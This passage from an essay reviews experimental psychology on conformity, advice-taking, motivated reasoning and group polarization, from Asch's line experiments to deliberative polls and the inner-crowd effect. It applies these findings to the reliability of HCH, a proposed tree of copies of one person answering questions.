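Deutsch and Gerard also tested a condition close to good faith. They told each of 15 people, seated behind partitions, that they belonged to a group of four and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets for every member. Each person's mistakes counted against the group, so the best way to help was to report what they saw. These people made an average of 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as people who had no shared prize.

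Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obligated to the others, and nobody in the comparison group did. Deutsch and Gerard took this as a sign that even a trivial sense of membership creates pressure to agree. The prize may also have made the others' answers seem more careful, and therefore better evidence. Good faith by definition excludes a wish for approval, but this experiment suggests that giving people a common aim can create one. Members of a standing assembly would be more exposed to this effect than copies in plain HCH.

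### Payment and difficulty

Paying people for right answers gives them a reason to care about accuracy, but they may still care about approval. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task in Switzerland with five accomplices in each group. Unpaid participants went along with a wrong majority 33% of the time, compared with 25% for those who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Payment therefore reduced conformity by about a quarter, and the researchers left open whether a larger payment would reduce it further.

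Raising the stakes for accuracy can increase conformity when the task is hard. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, asked people to identify figures they had just seen, after two accomplices had agreed on a wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate. When the task was easy, the prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%. When participants had only about a second to pick the figure out of a line-up, the prize raised conformity from 35% to 51%.

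This increase is not necessarily a bias. A witness who barely saw the suspect and badly wants to be right should consider what two other witnesses saw. If those two had been honest, following them would often have been wise. But the increase means sincere concern for the truth cannot be relied on to reduce conformity in HCH, where people send questions down the tree because they find them hard.

Franzen and Mader note that other experiments with payment have had conflicting results. In one, 391 people answered trivia questions online and could see the most popular answer to each. Paying them up to $3 for a correct answer made them choose the popular one more often. In another, conformity disappeared when people earned money for their own accuracy, but only ten people were in that condition.

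Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five questions about Swiss politics, after the accomplices had all said yes or all said no. When the group said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they should not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Every participant heard a group answer first, so the gap combines the effect of a unanimous yes with that of a unanimous no. If the two effects are equally strong, each changed about 19% of answers. The participants answered aloud, so they may have changed only their answers and not their minds. Opinions about unions can't be checked against anything like the matching line, so a copy who wanted to resist the group would have less evidence to rely on.

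### A single dissenter

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that students made errors 3.6% of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three, and 31.2% with fifteen. When one ally gave the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one accomplice chose a line even further off than the majority's.

An asker whose copies all agree could tell one of them to argue against the rest. If the others know that it is disagreeing on instructions, it may encourage them to resist the majority less than the dissenter encouraged Asch's students, who thought he meant what he said. Asch also found that when an ally joined the majority after resisting it with a student for six rounds, the student then yielded about as often as students who had been alone from the start.

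### More time

Unlimited time is the condition these experiments approximate least well. Asch gave 19 students 36 rounds with a wrong majority instead of 12, and they yielded 37.6% of the time. Nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later, but the students who had been yielding mostly kept yielding. The extra rounds added pressure as well as time, and each judgment was as hurried as before. In the original experiment, a student who yielded in every round said the others answered so fast that he had no time to think it over.

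People make slightly fewer errors when they can keep looking at the evidence. In half of the rounds, Deutsch and Gerard took the lines away before anyone answered. Across most of their conditions, people averaged 2.6 errors out of 12 in those rounds and 2.2 when the lines stayed in view. A copy who can return to the evidence has the same advantage. He may also be able to make a hard question easy by working on it for longer, and on easy questions the wish to be right reduced conformity.

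The evidence on time to talk is better. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) reviews research in which small groups made good use of their members' knowledge when they could discuss it without time pressure. Members could ask for the reasons behind an opinion, and a good argument then persuaded them more than a confident tone. Asch's students could not ask the others why they had chosen line 2. Because open discussion gives people reasons as well as time, these findings do not show how much a copy would gain from time alone if he received only an answer without reasons.

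### Countries, decades and individuals

Rates of conformity vary across time and culture, which suggests that conformity is not a fixed human trait. According to Franzen and Mader, Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of line experiments found an average error rate of 25% in 44 close replications. In a wider set of studies from 17 countries, Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that it was higher in collectivist societies, where people tend to put the group's interests ahead of their own.

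Later results do not follow a simple pattern. Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, close to Asch's figure from nearly seventy years earlier. They also cite rates of 35% among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina and 25% among 40 male students in Japan, a country people usually describe as more collectivist than Switzerland. Differences of this size could come from the small samples or from details of the task. Still, researchers keep finding conformity in very different places, though its strength varies. This fits both Heyes's view that people learn much of the tendency from those around them and the view that everyone inherits it and culture adjusts it.

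HCH copies one person, and differences between individuals are larger than differences between countries, so a designer might hope to choose someone like the quarter of Asch's students who never yielded. Intelligence and self-esteem would be poor guides, since Franzen and Mader found no clear link between either and yielding. Of the personality traits they measured, only openness was associated with less conformity, and they wanted that result replicated before anyone relied on it. The designer would have to test candidates directly, and someone who resists pressure about the length of a line might still yield to it about trade unions.

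### Advice from one person

Research on deference usually starts with a question such as the height of Mount Everest. A participant makes an estimate, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise their own. Psychologists measure how much the advice counted by calculating

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first says 8,000 metres, sees another person's estimate of 9,000 and changes to 8,300 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two people are equally well informed, the weight should be 0.5, which means moving halfway.

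People usually move less than that. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues reviewed 40 experiments of this kind, and in every one the average weight was below 0.5 in at least one condition. They also reviewed other tasks, such as choosing between two options with uncertain rewards after seeing what most people chose. Altogether, they found 45 studies in which people clearly made too little use of what others knew, and only a handful in which they made too much. In one study, 12 of 40 participants ignored the majority's choice completely. Paying people for accuracy reduces this underuse but doesn't eliminate it, and the pattern appears in China and Japan as well as in the West.

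Giving another person's estimate too little weight often reduces accuracy only slightly. If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, moving halfway toward the other's estimate makes the typical error 29% smaller, and moving only 30% of the way makes it 24% smaller. The loss is even smaller when copies consult each other. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, even moving halfway reduces the typical error by less than 3%.

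These results seem to contradict Asch's, but advice usually comes from one person, and a single opponent hardly moved Asch's students either. Participants in advice experiments also generally have no audience to please. People in the line experiments may therefore have given others' answers too little weight as evidence but often agreed with them anyway to avoid standing out.

### Rank and confidence

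Many people take advice from someone who outranks them, and Bang and Frith report that people treat rank, seniority, experience and confidence as signs of reliability. The junior doctor on the ward round would probably give too little weight to a stranger's guess about the dose and too much to the consultant's. Confidence is a particularly poor guide to reliability on the kind of question HCH would handle, because people tend to be overconfident about hard problems and underconfident about easy ones.

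Authority can also make people act against their own judgment. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the 1960s, 65% of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Obeying an order is different from believing an answer, but the drop suggests that much of an authority's power depends on being in the room, and copies in a tree only exchange messages.

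Copies also have no formal ranks, but a copy whose answer reaches the top of the ten-level tree has something like an expert's standing because of the amount of work behind that answer. Two copies who say they are 80% sure mean the same thing by it, so their confidence is easier to compare than that of strangers. But if Hugh is overconfident about hard questions, all of his copies are too.

### An answer from oneself

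The advice experiments suggest that a copy who has already made an estimate will give another copy's answer too little weight. But Morin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave too much weight to somebody else's estimate after being led to believe it was their own. People seem to overvalue any answer they regard as theirs, and a copy could easily regard another copy's answer that way.

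The asker is even more likely to trust too much. He often has no estimate of his own to defend, because he asked for help with something he couldn't do. He also chose to ask, and Morin and colleagues note that people who have to request information about others' choices tend to request too much of it, even when it is worthless. Deferring too much therefore seems the more likely mistake, especially near the top of the tree, where an asker can check very little.

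This is uncertain because nobody knows whether a person would regard a copy's answer as his own or as somebody else's. The participants in the mislabelling experiments believed they had made the estimate themselves, whereas a copy knows that another copy made it, on another occasion and perhaps after reading different material. A copy who has already spent a day on the question and reached a different answer may dismiss the other copy's answer as readily as a stranger's.

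### Two kinds of conformity in the tree

Plain HCH should remove much of the conformity that comes from seeking approval, because no group hears a copy's answer, though the copy may still want to please whoever asked the question. A standing assembly could vote in secret, but a secret ballot would not remove the feeling that one owes the group agreement. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, the people who yielded most were sitting behind partitions.

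Better conditions may increase information-driven conformity, because the opinions of honest and careful people are better evidence than those of careless people. Baron and colleagues found that people relied on others more when the question was hard and they badly wanted to be right. Relying on others improves the answer only if they have independent grounds for what they say, which copies who share an error lack.

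Deutsch and Gerard also tested having participants write down their own answers before seeing any others. Among anonymous participants, this reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90 when they wrote on an erasable pad and to 1.37 when they wrote on ordinary paper. It worked so well partly because the first answers were nearly always right. On a harder question, the same step could make a copy cling to his own mistake, which the advice experiments suggest he is already inclined to do. An asker who sent a lemma down the tree because he could not prove it would also have no answer to write down.

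## Polarization when people think longer, try to be fair and follow rules

A copy who works alone has no majority to follow, but his opinions may still become more extreme as he thinks. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues told students about fictitious strangers, some likable and some not, and had the students think quietly about them. After a few minutes the students liked the likable strangers more and the unlikable ones less. The psychologists Decker and Lord, who describe these experiments, suggest that people may polarize themselves to some extent this way, even without the influence of social media or angry politicians.

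### Ninety seconds of thought

In one of these experiments, reported in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students descriptions of imaginary people, each four or eight adjectives long. The students rated how much they liked each person, from −7 to +7. The experimenters then showed each student four of the descriptions again, choosing people the student had moderately liked or disliked. After seeing each description, the student spent 90 seconds either thinking about that person or working on an unrelated questionnaire. After thinking, 52.3% of ratings were more extreme than before, compared with 39.1% after the questionnaire.

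Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people add beliefs that fit the impression they already have. Someone who reads that a stranger is honest and patient may imagine that she is also a loyal friend, and then like her more because of it. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, explored whether time to think also polarizes attitudes by changing how people regard the thoughts they have already had.

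The effect was small and depended on how much the students knew. With four adjectives, thinking moved the average rating about half a point further from neutral, while the questionnaire moved it a third of a point back. With eight adjectives, thinking made no difference. Tesser and Cowan had expected this, because a fuller description leaves less to invent. A copy with a detailed file on his question may therefore be safer from this effect than one with a single sentence and a day to think about it.

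It is also unclear whether the students made a mistake. Honest and patient people may well be more loyal than average, so the students may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the description. Nobody can say whether they went too far, because the stranger they rated was not a real person whose traits could be checked.

More time to think could make polarization worse. Tesser and Cowan cite experiments by Tesser and Conlee, on political issues among other subjects, in which attitudes were more likely to become more extreme the longer people thought. These experiments tested only short periods of thought, so they don't show what happens after a month, when a person may have run out of supporting thoughts and begun to notice difficulties. The kind of thinking may matter too. According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*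 (2005), a doctoral dissertation, earlier research suggests that merely thinking about a subject makes attitudes more extreme and that analysing one's reasons makes them less extreme, though traits such as dogmatism may alter both effects. HCH encourages analysis because an asker has to break his question into parts, but he could also spend his day merely thinking about the answer he already favours.

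A person can also become more extreme by repeating an opinion. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) argue that people who keep expressing an attitude, even silently to themselves, may come to hold it more strongly. A copy in plain HCH has little opportunity for this because he answers only once, but a member of a standing assembly could defend the same opinion every week for a century.

### Whether reflective people are more partisan

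Thinking could still reduce polarization if people used the time to question their first reaction. Psychologists measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents.

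Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, gave three such questions to 1,750 American adults, then asked how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of a person's open-mindedness. Before rating the test, some participants read that people who accept climate change tend to do better on it, and others read that people who reject climate change do better. In a third group, which read neither claim, people on the left and right both gave the test an average rating of 3.0 on a six-point scale. Among participants who read that those who accept climate change do better, the left rated the test at 3.5 and the right at 2.4. Among those who read the opposite, the left rated it at 2.6 and the right at 3.1.

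Reflective people were no better at resisting this. Kahan found that among participants who read that sceptics did better on the test, the partisan gap in the chance of calling it valid was 28 percentage points wider for high scorers than for low scorers. Among those who read that sceptics did worse, the gap was about the same for high and low scorers.

Kahan thinks reflective people are better at working out which conclusion suits their side. He thinks this serves their interests, because a voter who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if her opinion offends them. If that is why people reason this way, a copy in HCH has less reason to do so, because he has no political friends to lose. He may still hold beliefs that the original person adopted to keep those friends, and if he is clever he may defend those beliefs well.

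Kahan's results also have a more charitable reading. Someone who has good grounds for thinking that her side is open-minded should trust a test of open-mindedness less when she learns that her side does badly on it. Reflective people might be more likely to notice this. Their ratings of the test would then look partisan even if they had no wish to protect their side.

Kahan and three colleagues then found a similar pattern with numbers, in an experiment described in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used tables of data like the following. Suppose that crime fell in 200 cities after they banned concealed handguns and rose in 70 others that did the same, while among cities without a ban it fell in 100 and rose in 20. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban (74%) than of those without (83%), but the ban can seem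 to work because 200 is the largest number in the table. Participants were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, and this bias was larger among those who were good with numbers.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that politics affects people's accuracy, but most have not found a larger bias among people who are good with numbers. Gustafsson and colleagues list two failures to replicate this larger bias and one experiment that found the opposite. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports another failure, although its participants did show partisan bias in general. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) bases the finding in its title on a large, representative American sample.

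Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argue the opposite, that people believe false political stories mainly because they don't think enough. They asked 3,446 people to rate the accuracy of real and fake news headlines. People who scored higher on the reflection test were better at telling the two apart, and Pennycook and Rand found no evidence that analytic thinking made partisan reasoning worse. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, extended this work to headlines that were misleading and heavily partisan but not outright false. Again, more reflective people were no more likely to fall for their own side's headlines.

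All of these studies compare reflective people with unreflective ones, whereas idealization would give the same person more time. Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) came closer to testing that in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*. They had people judge headlines in a hurry while holding a pattern in memory, then let them reconsider at leisure. With more time, people believed fewer false headlines, but Democrats and Republicans remained as far apart as before.

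Researchers have not settled whether elaborate reasoning strengthens motivated reasoning. A 2023 experiment by Bago and others suggested that it does, according to SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), a conference announcement of a plan to repeat the experiment with a better sample. Studies may disagree partly because they use different tasks. Fake headlines often contain something absurd that readers will notice if they stop to think, while a table about gun control does not.

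Gustafsson and colleagues tested what kind of help reduces the bias. They gave people in Britain a table on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. Participants did better when the right answer fitted their ideology. They then saw the same table with help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

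HCH could easily supply this kind of help, because an asker can have one copy calculate the percentages and another interpret them. The first copy needn't know what the numbers refer to, so his politics would not affect the arithmetic. But the asker has to realize that he needs the percentages, and if he looks at the 200 cities and sees the answer he expected, he has no reason to ask for them.

### Trying to be fair

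In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better research. Participants also reported becoming more convinced of their original views, but the experimenters did not measure this change directly.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tried two ways of correcting this bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to imagine, as they judged each study's methods, that the same study had produced the opposite result. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who read that murders had fallen after its introduction had to consider whether the methods would seem equally convincing if murders had risen.

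Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) reports that participants who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those who considered the opposite did not rate the study they agreed with as better, and reading the two studies did not push them further towards their original views.

A second experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Someone who wants to know whether a new colleague is outgoing may ask what she likes about parties, and she will probably be able to name something even if she isn't outgoing. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. The two experiments together involved 150 people. Lord and colleagues also got results without telling people to consider the opposite, by using materials that drew attention to the other possibility.

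These results are a problem for an idealization that supplies only good intentions. As far as anyone could tell, the people who tried to be fair had the aim that good faith requires. They probably believed they were succeeding, since people find it hard to see their own biases. But they lacked a method for being fair, which the experimenters had to supply.

Some American judges now instruct jurors to watch for implicit bias, meaning prejudice a person may not be aware of. Researchers tested such instructions on 120 small groups who watched a simulated drug trial in which the defendant was either Black or white. The instructions made participants more conscious of the need to be unbiased but did not measurably change their verdicts compared with the standard instructions.

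HCH can supply a method for being fair as well as the intention. An asker who wants to know whether a study is sound could send one copy the methods with the results removed, and send two others the complete study with opposite results. If those two disagree about the methods, the results have influenced at least one of them. This works even if both copies are biased and neither knows about the other. Real people find it hard to judge a study twice without remembering their first opinion, so copies have an advantage.

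The designers could also build the precaution into the tree, for example by pairing every question of the form "Why is this true?" with "Why is this false?" That would protect a person who never thinks to consider the opposite. But the designers would have to decide which precautions to require, which would add their judgment about how to reason to the person's own.

### Paying partisans to be accurate

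Some partisan disagreement is insincere, and good faith should remove that part. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as whether the economy had improved under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting that they didn't know, sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Many of these people had apparently been giving answers that favored their party without believing them.

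Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood (2018) applied the same idea to tables of numbers like the one about handguns. They announced the payment after people had seen the table, so it could affect what people reported but not how carefully they had read. Some participants then gave a correct answer that their side would dislike. Part of what looked like biased learning in earlier experiments was therefore biased reporting by people who had understood the table.

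A copy who wants the right answer has no reason to give one he knows is wrong, so HCH should be free of cheering. Paying people for correct answers is less informative about the bias that remains in people who believe what they say. It also can't be used on questions like whether the death penalty is just, because nobody can say which answer to pay for.

Sincere people also respond to evidence against their side more often than the death penalty experiment suggests. Guess and Coppock (2020) showed Americans evidence for or against raising the minimum wage and measured their opinions before and after. Evidence in favour raised support by about 0.6 points on the survey's scale, whether people had started with extreme or moderate positions. Evidence against lowered it by about 0.6 points among the moderates and 0.3 among the extreme, though the 0.3 figure is uncertain. Evidence against the raise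 moved people with extreme positions less, but there was no sign that either kind of evidence shifted their opinions in the opposite direction.

### Like-minded groups in Colorado

The evidence for polarization is much stronger when people who already agree talk to each other. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

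This was a group shift in each city, and together the two shifts split participants into camps, although nobody from Boulder had argued with anybody from Colorado Springs. Views within each group also became more alike. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) emphasize in a later article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, that the change appeared even in anonymous statements of opinion. If participants had been agreeing with the group just to avoid an argument, they had come to believe what they said.

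The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, had already argued that as a group becomes more extreme, its members grow more reluctant to mention facts that count against the emerging consensus (Sunstein 2000). The discussion then becomes more one-sided as it goes on, even if no member intends to hide anything, and this can make the group more extreme still.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin organizes discussions very differently. For a deliberative poll, he and his colleagues recruit a random sample of the public, pay people to attend, and send them briefing materials that are meant to be accurate and fair to all sides. They divide participants at random into small groups, so that most groups contain people who disagree. Moderators intervene lightly, and between discussions the groups question panels of experts. Participants give their opinions in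 anonymous questionnaires before and after the discussions, and they don't have to reach agreement.

The results can look like the opposite of those in Colorado. In one American poll, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, according to a Colorado Politics (2026) article on Fishkin's work. Many of the Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. During the discussions, they learned that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates.

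One result can't show what usually happens, so Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues combined 21 deliberative polls from several countries. The polls included 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 policy issues. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave 2,601 cases. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and looked for three kinds of distortion.

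Homogenization means that members of a group become more alike. The researchers measured it as the fall in the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely opinions are spread:

H = s₁ − s₂,

where s₁ is the spread before the discussion and s₂ the spread afterwards. Polarization, in their sense, is a group shift. If m₁ and m₂ are the group's average opinions before and after,

P = m₂ − m₁ when m₁ is above 0.5, and P = m₁ − m₂ when m₁ is below it.

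A group that starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.7 has a P of 0.1. If it ends at 0.55, P is −0.05 and the group has moderated. Domination means that the group's average moves towards the starting opinion of its more advantaged members. The researchers counted men, the better educated and the better off as more advantaged.

If the wish for approval drove discussions, they should produce all three distortions in most cases. The polls showed very little of any of them. Group members' opinions became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but their spread fell by only 0.013 on average. Groups polarized in 45.4% of cases, and on average they moved 0.022 towards the neutral point. They moved towards the opinions of advantaged members in 44.7% to 48.5% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Participants had not ignored the discussion, since the average person's opinion moved by 0.2, or most of one step on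 a five-step scale.

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues conclude that people were mostly weighing the merits of the policies. Their argument bears on HCH because they define the ideal almost as HCH does. They suppose that each person has a "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and that good deliberation should bring them closer to it. But nobody can observe that attitude. The figures rule out a strong general tendency to polarize, but a group that moved towards the wrong answer half the time and away from it the other half would produce the same averages.

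Averages can also miss changes within a group. If one member starts to support a carbon tax after hearing a good argument for it, and another stops supporting it after hearing a good argument against it, the average and the spread may not change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a computational study of opinion change in deliberation, finds that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, and warns that the usual measures of polarization can miss the resulting rearrangement of opinions.

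Moderation is not always an improvement either, although the political scientist Marina Lindell notes, in a review of research on when deliberation moderates opinions and when it polarizes them, that people normally regard it as the desirable outcome. If a town's residents mildly favour replacing its lead pipes, and then learn what lead does to children, they ought to end up strongly in favour. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues expect good deliberation to make opinions more extreme when ignorance or inattention had kept them lukewarm, and to moderate them when one-sided news had made them extreme.

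### Why like-minded groups shift

Research on group shift began in 1961, when James Stoner, a student at MIT, asked people to advise an imaginary engineer who could keep a secure job or join a promising new company that might fail. People gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend joining the company. Groups unexpectedly accepted more risk than their members had accepted individually. Psychologists later found that groups become more cautious when their members start out cautious.

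On one account, the cause is an unbalanced pool of arguments. Suppose five members of a school committee lean towards banning phones. Each knows two arguments for the ban and one against, and all fifteen arguments are different. If every argument multiplies the odds in its direction by 1.5, each member starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the ban, or 60%. Once they have shared everything, each knows ten arguments for and five against. The odds are now

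1.5¹⁰ / 1.5⁵ = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or 88%. Nobody gave way to pressure, but the committee went wrong if there were just as many good arguments against the ban and nobody in the room had heard them.

The other explanation is that people compare themselves with others. They like to see themselves as holding the views their group admires, and a little more firmly than average. A woman who thinks of herself as strict about phones learns at the meeting that everybody else is just as strict. To remain stricter than average, she has to take a stricter position, and so do the others who feel the same way. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found substantial evidence for both explanations. Arguments seem to matter more when a group wants the correct answer and its members respond privately, while comparison seems to matter more on questions of taste or value, when people answer in public.

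Copies who exchange only written messages may still undergo group shift, even if they never meet. Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues (2002) found that groups who discussed an issue by computer could polarize more when members could not see or identify one another, partly because they produced more new arguments. However, other researchers saw less polarization than they expected in a realistic online discussion.

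A third cause may act on each member separately. Brauer et al. (1995) point out that repeated exposure to an issue and extended thought about it can make a person's attitude more extreme even when they are alone, and a group discussion provides plenty of both. Some of the apparent group effect may therefore come from the time each member spends thinking about the issue.

### What a group of copies resembles

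Both accounts of group shift rely on differences between members that new copies lack, even though a group of copies seems to be the most like-minded group possible, and so an extreme version of the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs. Suppose the committee consists of five copies of one parent, who knows two arguments for the ban and one against. When they meet, each hears only the three arguments he already knows, so he should remain 60% sure. Comparison also gives him little reason to shift, because he knows in advance that the others are exactly as strict as he is and learns nothing that would make him feel average. Until they have separate experiences, the copies resemble Tesser's lone students more than they resemble a committee.

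The situation changes once the copies do research, which is the reason for having them. Suppose there are twenty good arguments on each side. Each of the five copies spends a day looking and, because he leans towards the ban, comes back with two new arguments for it and one against. If their asker starts undecided and takes these fifteen arguments as a fair sample, he ends the day 88% sure of the ban, when a fair search would have left him at 50%. The copies are now like the committee, except that they have all looked in the same places for the same reasons, while a committee of different parents might have included one who looked somewhere else.

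Plain HCH gives copies no way to see how they compare with one another. Comparison could return in a standing assembly, where members have time to become different from one another and to notice who is admired. If the assembly prizes rigour, it might demand more of it each year, as every member tries to be slightly more rigorous than the rest.

### Which rules copies could adopt

Like-minded people can avoid becoming more extreme if they follow suitable rules. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) tested this in Finland with groups whose members already agreed on an issue. Some groups talked freely, while others had a facilitator and rules, such as respecting other opinions and giving reasons for one's own. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme. This experiment is closer to deliberation among copies than any deliberative poll is, since the members were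 alike and only the rules differed.

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues suggest which features of the polls matter most, though they have not varied them one at a time. HCH can easily copy two of these features, both procedural. Participants do not have to reach a decision together, so nobody has a reason to give in for the sake of agreement. They also avoid announcing their overall opinions during the discussion. They may say that a policy would raise rents, or that higher rents would be unfair, but not that they favour or oppose it, and nobody calls for a show of hands. An asker in HCH could follow the same rule by requesting considerations and withholding his own conclusion. Plain HCH already takes no votes, but a standing assembly would have to forbid them.

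One copy could act as moderator, keeping time, making sure everyone answers the question, and reminding the others to give reasons. But he would find the same arguments persuasive as the others did, so he might not notice when the discussion had become one-sided. A written checklist that required three arguments against each proposal before anyone could accept it, for example, would be more reliable than his sense of fairness.

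The third feature that Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues emphasize is the mixture of people, which requires people other than Hugh. A random sample includes tenants and landlords, who can tell each other things about renting that the other group would not have thought to ask. When organizers at a series of American town hall meetings seated participants at tables at random, the patterns of persuasion did not fit the usual finding that small groups polarize. A copy of Hugh can argue the landlord's case if asked, and may do it well, but if Hugh has never managed a building, the copy has to construct that case without first-hand experience, from what Hugh knows and can look up.

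Balanced briefings fall somewhere in between. Copies can read whatever HCH gives them access to, so a person could have one set of copies collect the best material for his view and another set collect the best material against it. But he still decides when the two files are equally good, and the death penalty experiments suggest he will find the file against his view weaker. It would be safer to use briefings that people on both sides had written and approved before the process began.

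One of the Republicans who believed that undocumented immigrants pay no taxes could have corrected that belief alone by looking up the figures. In a tree made entirely of copies of him, every copy would start with the same belief, and a rule against voting would not change it. The copies could correct the mistake within a day if one thought to ask whether the belief was true and another had access to the tax records. In a deliberative poll, he didn't have to think of the question himself, because the briefing covered it and another participant might also have raised it.

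## What people do with their own estimates and arguments

A new participant in a deliberative poll may know something that the others don't, while a new copy of Hugh knows only what Hugh knew when he was copied, plus whatever the copy has read since. The copy's contribution depends on how much his mistakes differ from those of the other copies.

### What an average can remove

Suppose n copies each estimate the cost of a bridge. Write s for the typical size of one copy's error, so that each estimate has variance s², and r for the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum is made up of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

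s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If s is £10 million and r is 0.5, one copy is typically wrong by £10 million, the average of ten copies by about £7.4 million, and the average of infinitely many by about £7.1 million. If their errors were unrelated, the average of ten copies would typically be wrong by about £3.2 million. The earlier argument that repeated checking gradually removes errors relied on the errors being unrelated.

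The formula also leaves out any bias that pushes every copy the same way every time, because variance measures only how much estimates scatter. If Hugh always forgets the approach roads and comes out £5 million too low, adding copies doesn't reduce that bias. The typical error is then √(25 + 55), or £8.9 million, with ten copies and £8.7 million with infinitely many.

Exact copies in identical circumstances have an r of 1, so averaging can help only if they read different things or the asker words the question differently for each.

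### Pearls in a champagne glass

In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people general-knowledge questions, then asked them to guess again, and found that averaging each person's two guesses improved accuracy. The benefit was larger when people waited before guessing again, but a preregistered replication by Steegen (2014) did not find that waiting increased the benefit.

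Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed a much larger dataset, all 1.2 million guesses from a contest run by a Dutch casino chain. For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors could win a share of €100,000 by guessing how many pearls, diamonds or casino chips filled a container shaped like a champagne glass. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. In 2013, the average of a person's first two guesses had a squared error 21% lower than the first guess and 10% lower than the second.

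Further guesses soon stopped helping. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated that unlimited guesses from one person would be worth as much as single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from players getting better at the task, and without this learning the figure was 1.5 to 1.6.

The formula for averages explains why the ceiling is so low. Averaging infinitely many guesses from one person leaves a variance of rs², while averaging one guess each from T unrelated people leaves s²/T, so the two are equal when T = 1/r. The correlation r was above 0.8 when players entered two guesses at the same moment, so averaging one person's guesses could help at most as much as averaging guesses from 1.25 people. When several weeks passed between the guesses, r was about 0.5, which raises that limit to two people. Players chose when to guess again and could talk to other people in the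 meantime, so the waiting may not explain all of the difference.

Waiting might help partly because people forget their first guess and approach the problem afresh. A new copy of Hugh has never seen the first copy's guess, but he starts in the same state of mind as the copy who made it, so he may well repeat it. Designers could copy Hugh on several days over a few months, which would bring the copies closer to the players who waited. An asker can also tell each copy to start from different assumptions. Earlier experiments found that this made a person's second guess more useful.

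Neither method would have corrected the error that most players shared, and combining different people's guesses doesn't correct it either. In 2015 the typical guess was 86% too high, and combining more than 400,000 guesses gave an answer better than only about half of the individual ones. Combining different people's guesses does cancel the errors peculiar to each person, which copies of one person would keep in full. Guessing the number of pearls in a glass leaves little room for such personal errors. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect them to matter more in many other settings, so one person's repeated guesses would be even less useful there.

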